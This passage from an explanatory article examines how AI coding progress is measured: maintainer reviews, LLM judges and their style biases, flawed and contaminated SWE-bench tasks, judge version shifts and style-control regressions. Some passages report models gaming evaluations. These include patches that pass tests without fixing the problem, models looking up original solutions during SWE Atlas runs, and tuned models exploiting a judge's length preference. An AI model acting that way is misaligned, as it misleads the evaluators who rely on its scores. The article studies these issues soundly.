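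These errors correspond to typical misses of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the three patterns predict almost equally badly. The method also puts the steady rise at a disadvantage, because leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet means extending a line back eight months from four closely spaced models. The flat line predicts best even though it shows no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes as large. A method that misses that improvement can't rule out smaller ones later in 2025.

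Readers who disputed the post objected to the choice of models. Three of the five are from Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line, and a series of only flagship models might show a clearer trend. The data also end before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered a noticeable improvement. The post already included a reply to this second objection, which is that people made similar claims throughout 2025 and the acceptance rates didn't support them. Another reader partly agreed with the post, arguing that models improve in occasional jumps while their harnesses improve steadily. METR's study can't test this because it used only one harness.

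I think the data support only a modest version of the claim. They show no clear rise in acceptance among the four models released between February and September 2025, but they cover only five models and are too noisy to rule one out.

### Evidence from newer models

As of November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. Other researchers have compared newer models using other methods.

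*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108, while the newer DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79. To make the quality comparison fair, the study used only tasks that both models in a family had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. CodeQL checked these patches for security, reliability and maintainability problems, and CodeScene checked them for maintainability. Both programs analyze code without running it.

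Neither program showed a significant difference between the older and newer models. But CodeQL's counts were identical for most pairs of patches, which suggests that it is too coarse for small patches. Both programs may also miss the faults that METR's maintainers cared about, such as ignoring a project's own conventions. So although newer models clearly solved more tasks, it is still unclear whether they also wrote better solutions to the same tasks.

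Evidence from real projects is more favourable, though less controlled. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) examined tests that Claude models wrote for the software project Quay. It found critical flaws in 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Opus 4.5 and earlier models, but in only 8 of 214 (3.7%) by Opus 4.6 and later ones. The two groups of models wrote tests for different code, so some of the improvement could be due to the later models having easier code to test.

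Maintainers also pass judgment on a patch when they revert it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 contributions from five commercial coding agents and comparable human developers through review, merging and 90 days of maintenance. Maintainers reverted Codex's changes half as often as human changes, and Devin's 1.3 times as often. The study compares products rather than model generations, and people may give different agents different kinds of work. With data on which model version wrote each change, revert rates could become a useful measure of progress that doesn't depend on a reviewer's first impression.

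### When style is quality

METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The table shows how the results changed between successive Claude models in the study.

| Models compared | Patches that passed the tests | Main change in the reviews |
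|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 → 51 | Many more accepted, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Opus 4 | 51 → 60 | Few more accepted, but more that fell short only on code quality |
| Claude Opus 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 → 63 | Mostly better code quality |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, so the test results don't reflect most of what the maintainers saw as an improvement. A judge's scores wouldn't reflect it either if a correction removed all effects of style. Conversely, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was much lower.

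In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example of style that matters. They work for Cognition, which makes Devin, and their benchmark has 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each maintainer divided the requirements into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important signs of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

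One task asks the model to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and send every warning through it. When a warning has several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sends the first line through the new function and prints the others directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest still appear on the screen. The maintainer therefore made this a blocker.

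On FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 13.4%. But FrontierCode can't serve as an independent check on LLM judges, because an LLM grades many of its code-quality requirements. Lu and colleagues try to limit grading errors by having each task's author write a deliberately bad solution that might fool the grading and an unusual but valid one that should pass.

### What judges and developers prefer

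Style can be part of quality, but a judge may still reward the wrong style. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar et al., 2026) compared the preferences of 13 judges with the choices of developers who had used coding models in their own work. For each choice, a developer saw two models' answers and picked one. The study used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing a selected piece of code on request, and answering requests for code in a chat.

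Their method, TRACE, estimates how much weight developers and judges give to different features:

1. An LLM and three engineers look at pairs of answers and describe how they differ. Combining their descriptions gives a rubric of ten items for each setting, such as "robustness and error handling".
2. Another LLM, GPT-5.1, compares the two answers on each item i. The score sᵢ is 1 if the first answer is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equal.
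3. A logistic regression finds the weights β that best predict which answer the developers chose:

   P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀))).

4. A separate regression does the same for each judge's choices. Subtracting the developers' weight from the judge's shows whether the judge cares more or less about that item.

For example, a difference of 0.355 means that being better on an item multiplies an answer's odds of winning by a factor 1.4 times as large with the judge as with developers (exp(0.355) ≈ 1.4). The table shows some of the larger differences.

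| Setting | What the rubric item rewards | Judge | Difference in weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Matching the intended behaviour | GPT-5 | +0.574 | ×1.8 |
| Completion | Explicit, self-explanatory code | GPT-5 | −0.500 | ×0.6 |
| Chat | Clear, detailed explanations | GPT-5 | +0.355 | ×1.4 |
| Chat | Detail specific to the problem's domain | GPT-5 mini | −0.625 | ×0.5 |
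| Editing | Explicit code and documentation | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.534 | ×0.6 |
| Editing | Explicit code and documentation | Skywork Critic | +0.489 | ×1.6 |

In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. If newer models explain more, judges' scores would show progress that developers don't see. In completion, judges gave less weight than developers to explicit code, such as a variable called `user_count` instead of `uc`, so they would understate the progress of a newer model that used clearer names. The two editing judges in the table err in opposite directions, so switching between them could change the trend.

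Some of these individual differences may be due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 rubric items, there are 390 comparisons, and about 20 would look significant by chance at the 95% confidence level. Mittal and colleagues found 35. Their combined analysis of all the judges is stronger evidence, and it found significant differences on 8 of the 30 items. But they compare every judge with the same estimate of developers' preferences, so an error in that estimate would create a similar gap for many judges. GPT-5.1 also determines which answer counts as clearer or more robust, so its own preferences affect the weights.

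The judges predicted developers' choices poorly overall. The best judge agreed with the developer 68% of the time in completion, 67% in chat and 56% in editing, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement arises because developers have different tastes. In a check of 30 examples per setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time in completion, 70% in chat and 67% in editing. So in chat, the best judge predicted a developer's choice about as well as other people did.

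Developers who quickly pick a completion also apply a different standard from maintainers who review code. The developers want to continue working on the current file, while the maintainers have to look after the code for years.

### Tests that reject working code

Comments and explanations don't affect test results, but tests can impose arbitrary requirements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problems the engineers found.

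They judged 59.4% of the audited tasks to be seriously flawed:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5%) require details that the task never mentions. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A solution that uses any other name fails, even if it fixes the problem.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for extra functionality. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
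- **Other problems** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks where flaws were most likely. It corresponds to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

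If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score about 84%, and a model that already scores 80% could gain only about four more points. Flawed tests therefore understate progress among the highest-scoring models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its project and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave 249 (34.1%).

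Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some of the flaws make scores too high. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents judged this to be true of 4.1%. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the other tasks could score at most 70%, so at least 10 percentage points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions could explain some of those points.

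Changes to the harness can also raise test scores, which can be mistaken for progress in the models. When Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. Epoch retested key models, and its default chart now leaves out the older runs. METR's study used runs from before the upgrade.

### Answers that models remember

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it exaggerates progress if newer models were trained on more of the solutions than older ones.

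OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, tests and accepted fix, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. An LLM judge rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorized details of at least some tasks. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a fix had added, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

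A model can even pass a flawed test from memory. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. The best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. That doesn't prove the rise came from memory, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

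The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and anyone can check the examples of flawed tests.

Giving models new tasks of the same kind is a direct way to measure the effect. Mercor, a data vendor, lists scores on the original benchmark and on its own extended version. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.5% on the original and 63.3% on the extended version, and Claude Opus 5 scores 93.5% and 82.0%. All five models on the list score lower on the extended version, which could be due to contamination or to harder tasks. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 5 points on the original and by almost 19 on the extended version, so the original benchmark appears to understate progress here rather than exaggerate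 it.

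## What happens to the trend when the judge changes?

An LLM judge is itself a model, and it goes out of date. An old judge may not be able to assess newer models' code properly. If evaluators switch to a new one, its scores are not on the same scale as the old ones, so a rise or fall at the switch may be due entirely to the change of judge.

### Old judges and newer answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned judges, which are models with extra training in how to judge. They tested how well these judges handle answers from models newer than the ones the judges learned from.

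1. They collected 20 answers per question from each of nine models, for olympiad-style mathematics problems and for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Each pair for the judge had one right and one wrong answer, both from the same model.
2. They split the models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%.
3. GPT-4o judged the pairs and explained its verdicts, which supplied examples of correct and incorrect judging.
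4. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) on these examples in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate correct judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones, and the third recipe combines the two.

A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders. On mathematics, the Mistral judge trained with DPO on older models' answers was right on 68.56% of pairs from older models and 65.36% of pairs from newer ones. The version trained on newer models' answers was right on 66.30% of the older models' pairs and 69.73% of the newer models' pairs. The table uses "old judge" and "new judge" for these two kinds of training, and gives differences in percentage points.

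| Measure | Definition | Mistral with DPO | All nine judges, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Old judge's accuracy on newer answers minus its accuracy on older answers | −3.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | New judge's accuracy minus old judge's, both on newer answers | +4.4 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | New judge's accuracy minus old judge's, both on older answers | −2.3 | −3.3 to +2.1 |

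Every old judge did worse on newer answers, but outdated training may not be the main reason. Before any training in judging, the three base models were also 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the newer answers, with an average drop of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Both sets of pairs cover the same questions, so the most likely explanation is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a yes-or-no judge would accept more of the failures or reject more of the working answers, so the trend could overstate or understate progress.

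Training on newer answers still helped every judge. Singh and colleagues also tried updating old judges with a shorter round of training on newer answers. They concluded that this gave nearly the full benefit of training from scratch for two of the three models, but their accuracy figures don't support that. On newer answers, the updated judges scored 37.2%, 54.8% and 66.1%, compared with 40.9%, 59.2% and 69.7% for judges trained on newer answers from the start. For Ministral and Mistral, the update improved accuracy by less than a percentage point over the old judge.

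The study has no coding tasks, and the size of the effect depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, the old judges lost at most 1.8 points on newer answers. The fine-tuned judges are much smaller than the general-purpose models that usually grade code, such as the one used in *SWE Atlas*. As in CodeJudgeBench, each pair came from a single model, so the study measures how well judges find errors, not how their style offsets change.

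Backward compatibility matters most to anyone maintaining a trend. On older mathematics answers, the new judges were on average only 1.1 points less accurate than the old ones, and on MMLU-Pro they were about as accurate or slightly more accurate. If the same holds for code, a new judge can regrade the old releases with little loss of accuracy.

### Larger and later judges

A higher version number doesn't guarantee a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, as judges. They graded the same stored answers from four datasets, none of them about code. Three datasets contained pairs of answers, and the fourth contained single answers to technical support questions.

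Replacing the Qwen3 1.7B judge with the 4B version raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, the set with superficially appealing wrong answers, and also raised it on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Of the 18 single-step upgrades on the paired datasets, only these two had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. On the PandaLM dataset, the 32B judge was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B judge (76.9% versus 77.9%). No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

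The stronger judges were still biased, but less so. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. Adding harmless padding swayed the small Qwen judge about 55% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13%.

Two equally accurate judges can also produce different trends. If each is right on 80% of items but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 40% of the items. The trends would differ if one judge's mistakes favoured newer models and the other's favoured older ones.

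### Linking scores through an anchor set

Suppose an old judge scored model A at 60 and model B at 70. A new judge then scores the next release, C, at 66. The evaluator also has the new judge grade B's stored solutions, and B gets 62. C is therefore 4 points ahead of B on the new judge's scale, although a plot of each model's original score would show a drop from 70 to 66.

B's stored solutions are serving as an anchor set, a stored set of outputs that every new judge scores again. The anchor set links the two scales because the code in it stays the same, so any change in its score must come from the judge. To put C on the old scale, the evaluator adds the 8 points that B lost:

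C on the old scale = 66 + (70 − 62) = 74.

This calculation assumes that C would have lost the same 8 points. To check the assumption, the evaluator has the new judge score A too:

| Model | Old judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, few comments | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| B, many comments | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| C | not scored | 66 | unknown |

If a new judge lowers model A's score by 2 points and model B's by 8, from 70 to 62, the new judge might be 2 points stricter with every model, while the old judge had also given B a 6-point bonus for its comments. The right adjustment for model C, which scored 66 with the new judge, then depends on C's style. If C comments heavily, the old judge would have given it 74, 4 points more than B. If C writes few comments, the old judge would have given it 68, 2 points less than B. Averaging the two changes gives a correction of 5 points and a score of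 71, which is wrong in both cases.

An offset based on one model is therefore safe only if both judges score style the same way. That is hard to assume, since even two DeepSeek releases differed in how much they favoured their own answers.

It is better to have both judges score all the stored outputs, including C's, while the old judge is still available. This gives two complete trends, each on a single scale. If both put C ahead of B, the conclusion doesn't depend on which judge is used. If the old judge gives C 68 and the new one gives it 66, they disagree about whether C is an improvement, and the evaluator knows which solutions to test or show to a maintainer. A single adjusted trend line would hide this disagreement. Agreement doesn't prove progress, though, because two judges can share a bias.

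Rescoring everything also avoids a build-up of error. If the difference between two judges' scores for a solution has a standard deviation of 15 points, an anchor set of 100 solutions gives the average difference with a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5 points. After four changes of judge, with each judge linked only to the one before, the standard error is 1.5 × √4 = 3 points. Biases in the same direction add up faster because they don't cancel.

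### How much do real judges shift?

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open judges score the same stored texts. Most of the texts were machine learning research proposals, but one experiment used 48 short Python programs, half of them correct and half with a deliberately inserted bug. The table gives the shift in average score, in standard deviations. "Unclear" means the margin of error included zero.

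| Change of judge | Research proposals | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.08 more lenient (unclear) |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (unclear) | 0.19 stricter (unclear) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.79 more lenient |

When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 3.1 as the judge, the average score for the same Python programs rose from 5.04 to 6.83. A leaderboard that changed judges between two releases would have shown this as a large gain. The new version distinguished correct from broken programs about as well as the old one. But it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no adjustment could have recovered a ranking. Evaluators therefore need anchor sets from the kind of task whose progress they are tracking.

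New judges aren't reliably stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the proposals, while the larger of two DeepSeek V4 models was more lenient than the smaller one.

The average change in scores can hide the problem with a constant offset, as it did with Gemma. The newer version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on proposals that human reviewers had rated in the bottom third, and 0.43 more lenient on those in the top third. These changes nearly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have seen little to correct. A code judge that changed in this way would score weak older releases lower and strong newer ones higher, making the trend steeper. The steeper trend might be more accurate, because Gemma 4 agreed with the human reviewers better than any of the other five judges did, but the new scores still wouldn't be comparable with the old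 ones.

A more flexible formula helps only a little. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones, which allows the scale to stretch as well as shift. For both Qwen and Gemma, the line explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Much of that variation was random for Qwen, but it was mostly repeatable for Gemma. No formula that uses only the old score can predict this variation, since two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones.

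### How many anchors?

Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 anchors, including both good and bad examples, are enough to tell whether a new judge is working normally. Estimating the size of a shift in its scores takes more anchors. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 appeared 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, but on 220 other proposals the difference was 0.73. With a pass mark of 6, the two judges gave different verdicts on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the other proposals. A correction based on the anchors reduced the 33% to 19%.

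Most coding benchmarks are small enough that there is little reason to limit the number of judge calls. Ten releases' solutions to the 284 tasks in SWE Atlas come to 2,840 stored answers, while Zhang and Yang made 14,882 judge calls for one study.

If an evaluator must choose a subset, it should include code from old and new models, terse and heavily commented code, and working and failing solutions. An anchor set with only old models' code can't show that a new judge favors the style of recent models.

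Some verdicts change even when the judge doesn't, so a judge should score the same items repeatedly before being compared with another judge. When GPT-5.5 scored the 220 proposals twice, 18% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed 27%, so only about nine points of that came from the new version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the share of items whose verdict ever changed across repeated runs varied roughly 40-fold between judges.

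### Judges that disappear

Both judges can score the stored outputs only while both are available, and that period can be short. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* reports that on September 30, 2026, the company told developers it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most recent judge in Jin and Chen's study of rejected working code, so after that date other researchers can't repeat that part of the experiment through Anthropic's API.

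Claude Opus 4.5, the SWE Atlas judge, may not be available for long either. Google Cloud lists its retirement from that platform as "not sooner than Nov 24, 2026". Once the model is no longer available, nobody can extend the existing SWE Atlas series on its original scale. The stored answers would still be useful, because a successor could regrade them all.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again. Until then, preserving the weights doesn't help outside evaluators, who need to run the models.

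Open models avoid this problem because evaluators can keep their own copy of the weights. That makes a downloaded judge a good choice for continuity, even if a better commercial model provides the main scores. However, a downloaded judge stays the same while the code it has to grade changes, which is the weakness that Singh and colleagues studied.

### Updates behind a model name

A judge can also change without an announcement. Some model names are aliases that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. tianpan.co's *The LLM Judge Is a Versioned Dependency, Not Neutral Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a provider can change the weights behind a name ending in "-latest", which leaves old and new scores on different scales. The plot would then show a jump in quality on a date when no coding model had changed.

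Using a dated version, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, removes the most obvious cause of changes in the judge. But Zhang and Yang caution that a provider could still alter how it runs a dated model. They also couldn't control the randomness of the two GPT judges' answers, because the service rejected the relevant settings.

Evaluators can detect changes in the judge by having it score the same anchor set at regular intervals. If average scores from repeated runs on one day are within half a point of each other, and next month's average is three points higher, something about the judge has changed. The evaluator should then rescore the affected releases before adding anything to the trend. This check only works if the prompt, settings and code stay exactly the same, since a small edit to the prompt could also shift the scores.

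### Changes in how models do the tasks

Rescoring stored code can't correct for a change in how the models produced it. On the Test Writing page of SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues announced two such changes on July 28, 2026. They raised the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models such as Muse Spark and GLM 5.2, and they changed the dataset after noticing that models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 had begun looking up the original projects' solutions, either online or in installed packages.

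These changes could push scores in opposite directions. Extra steps may help a model finish a task it would otherwise have abandoned, while blocking access to the solutions should lower the scores of models that relied on them. Both changes are reasonable, but a comparison between a model tested in June and one tested in August mixes their effects with any real progress, even if the judge is identical in both months and grades every answer correctly.

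To separate a new model's improvement from the effect of new rules, evaluators need to rerun at least one older model under those rules. Suppose the older model B solves 40% of the tasks with 250 steps and 44% with 500, and the newer model C solves 50% with 500. Four points of the apparent ten-point gain come from the extra steps, and C is 6 points ahead under equal conditions. In SWE Atlas, the step limit and the dataset changed at the same time, so separating their effects would take runs with only the step limit raised and others with only the dataset changed.

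If the older model is no longer available, its logs can provide a rough upper bound on the effect of the extra steps. A higher step limit can help only on tasks where the model ran out of steps. If the model ran out on 5 of the 90 Test Writing tasks and failed all five, raising the limit could have added at most about 5.6 points, apart from random variation between runs.

Such reruns are also urgent because companies retire models. On June 5, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was deprecating Claude Opus 4.1, the oldest model in the SWE Atlas trend. Future judges can still grade its stored answers, but once the model is unavailable, nobody can find out how it would have done with 500 steps.

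## How can style be separated from capability?

Even with the same judge and rules, a trend includes each release's style offset. Evaluators can remove it in two main ways. They can count style features in each solution and use a regression to estimate how much those features affected the verdicts, or they can rewrite the code in another style and have the judge score it again. The regression takes less work because it needs only the outputs and verdicts an evaluator already has, but rewriting gives stronger evidence.

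### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known regression is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced in August 2024 as a version of the ratings on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). Visitors to the website enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The same calculation also works for an LLM judge's pairwise verdicts.

An ordinary rating explains each win by the difference in strength between the two models. Style control adds a second term:

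log(P / (1 − P)) = (β_A − β_B) + γ·z.

P is the probability that model A wins, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that win. β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z is how much more of a style feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is how much voters reward that feature. As in an ordinary rating, a program fits the strengths to the observed votes, but here it also fits γ. With several features, each has its own γ and z.

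LMSYS counted each answer's tokens, markdown headers, lists and bold passages. For each of these four features, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. It then put the features on a common scale.

If a newer release beats an older one in 64% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.575. If its longer answers account for 0.24 of that, 0.335 remains, which corresponds to a win rate of 58%. On the Elo scale used in chess, its lead shrinks from 100 points to 58. An effect of 0.24 is realistic, because the coefficient for length in Chatbot Arena was 0.249 per unit on the common scale.

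The table shows how the correction changed some models' ranks. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (August 2024) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

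GPT-4o-mini ranked ten places above the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released eight months earlier, but the two models tied after the correction for style. Much of GPT-4o-mini's apparent lead therefore probably came from longer and more heavily formatted answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well ahead of Claude 3 Opus after the correction.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers to 805 instructions against baseline answers, which also come from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge favoured long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

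They fitted a regression with three terms:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ·tanh(d) + instruction term.

The length difference d is measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens out as d grows, so making an already long answer longer has little effect. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all 805 instructions.

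The correction was tested by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A good correction should give the same model similar scores under both prompts. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Uncorrected: concise → detailed | Length-controlled: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
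| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, reducing the variation in its scores from 41 points to 10, and even better for Mixtral. But the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still varied by about 12 points, not much less than before. The correction may have missed part of the judge's preference for length, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

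Length control also changed which models seemed to be ahead. An open model called Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM had an uncorrected win rate of 33.2%, about twice that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). With length control, the two were almost level, at 29.7% and 30.2%. Open models tuned on preferences fell furthest. Dubois and colleagues note that we would expect this if those models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

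The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also favour long answers, so agreement with them can't show that the correction removed the right amount of length bias.

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Because all the short answers lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that longer answers would have won. A penalty that keeps the length coefficient small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. The same could happen by accident with code if a model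 writes a short stub whenever it can't solve a task.

### Tone and emojis

By 2025, newer chat models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. That April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji count and answer tone to Chatbot Arena's regression. An LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive.

The table compares the coefficients with those from 2024. A positive number means that voters favoured the feature.

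| Feature | 2024: length and formatting | 2024: formatting only | 2025: all features | 2025: tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.238 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 | |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 | |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | | | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | | | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | | | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | | | −0.026 | −0.046 |
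| Negative tone | | | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | | | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length still had by far the largest effect, and emojis had almost none. But controlling for style and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone.

A simple count of wins makes tone look more important than it is. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but some of those wins may have come from better models that also happened to write very positive answers. The regression accounts for this by including a separate strength term for each model.

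### Current use

Leaderboards still use this kind of regression, mostly for chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Its users preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. About 12% of the prompts were about coding, but the regression uses the same style features for every kind of prompt.

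Arena still publishes a style-controlled table for text. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public dataset lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a maintainer added the model.

Arena has also extended the method to other biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two terms to its ratings in May 2026, when it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for voters favoring models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The correction covers the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but the announcement doesn't mention Code Arena, the site's leaderboard for coding.

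Headers and bold text matter little in a program, so a style correction for code would need other features, such as comment lines, name length, the number of functions and the amount of error handling. Mittal and colleagues used code features in a regression, but to compare judges with developers, not to correct a leaderboard.

### What a regression can get wrong

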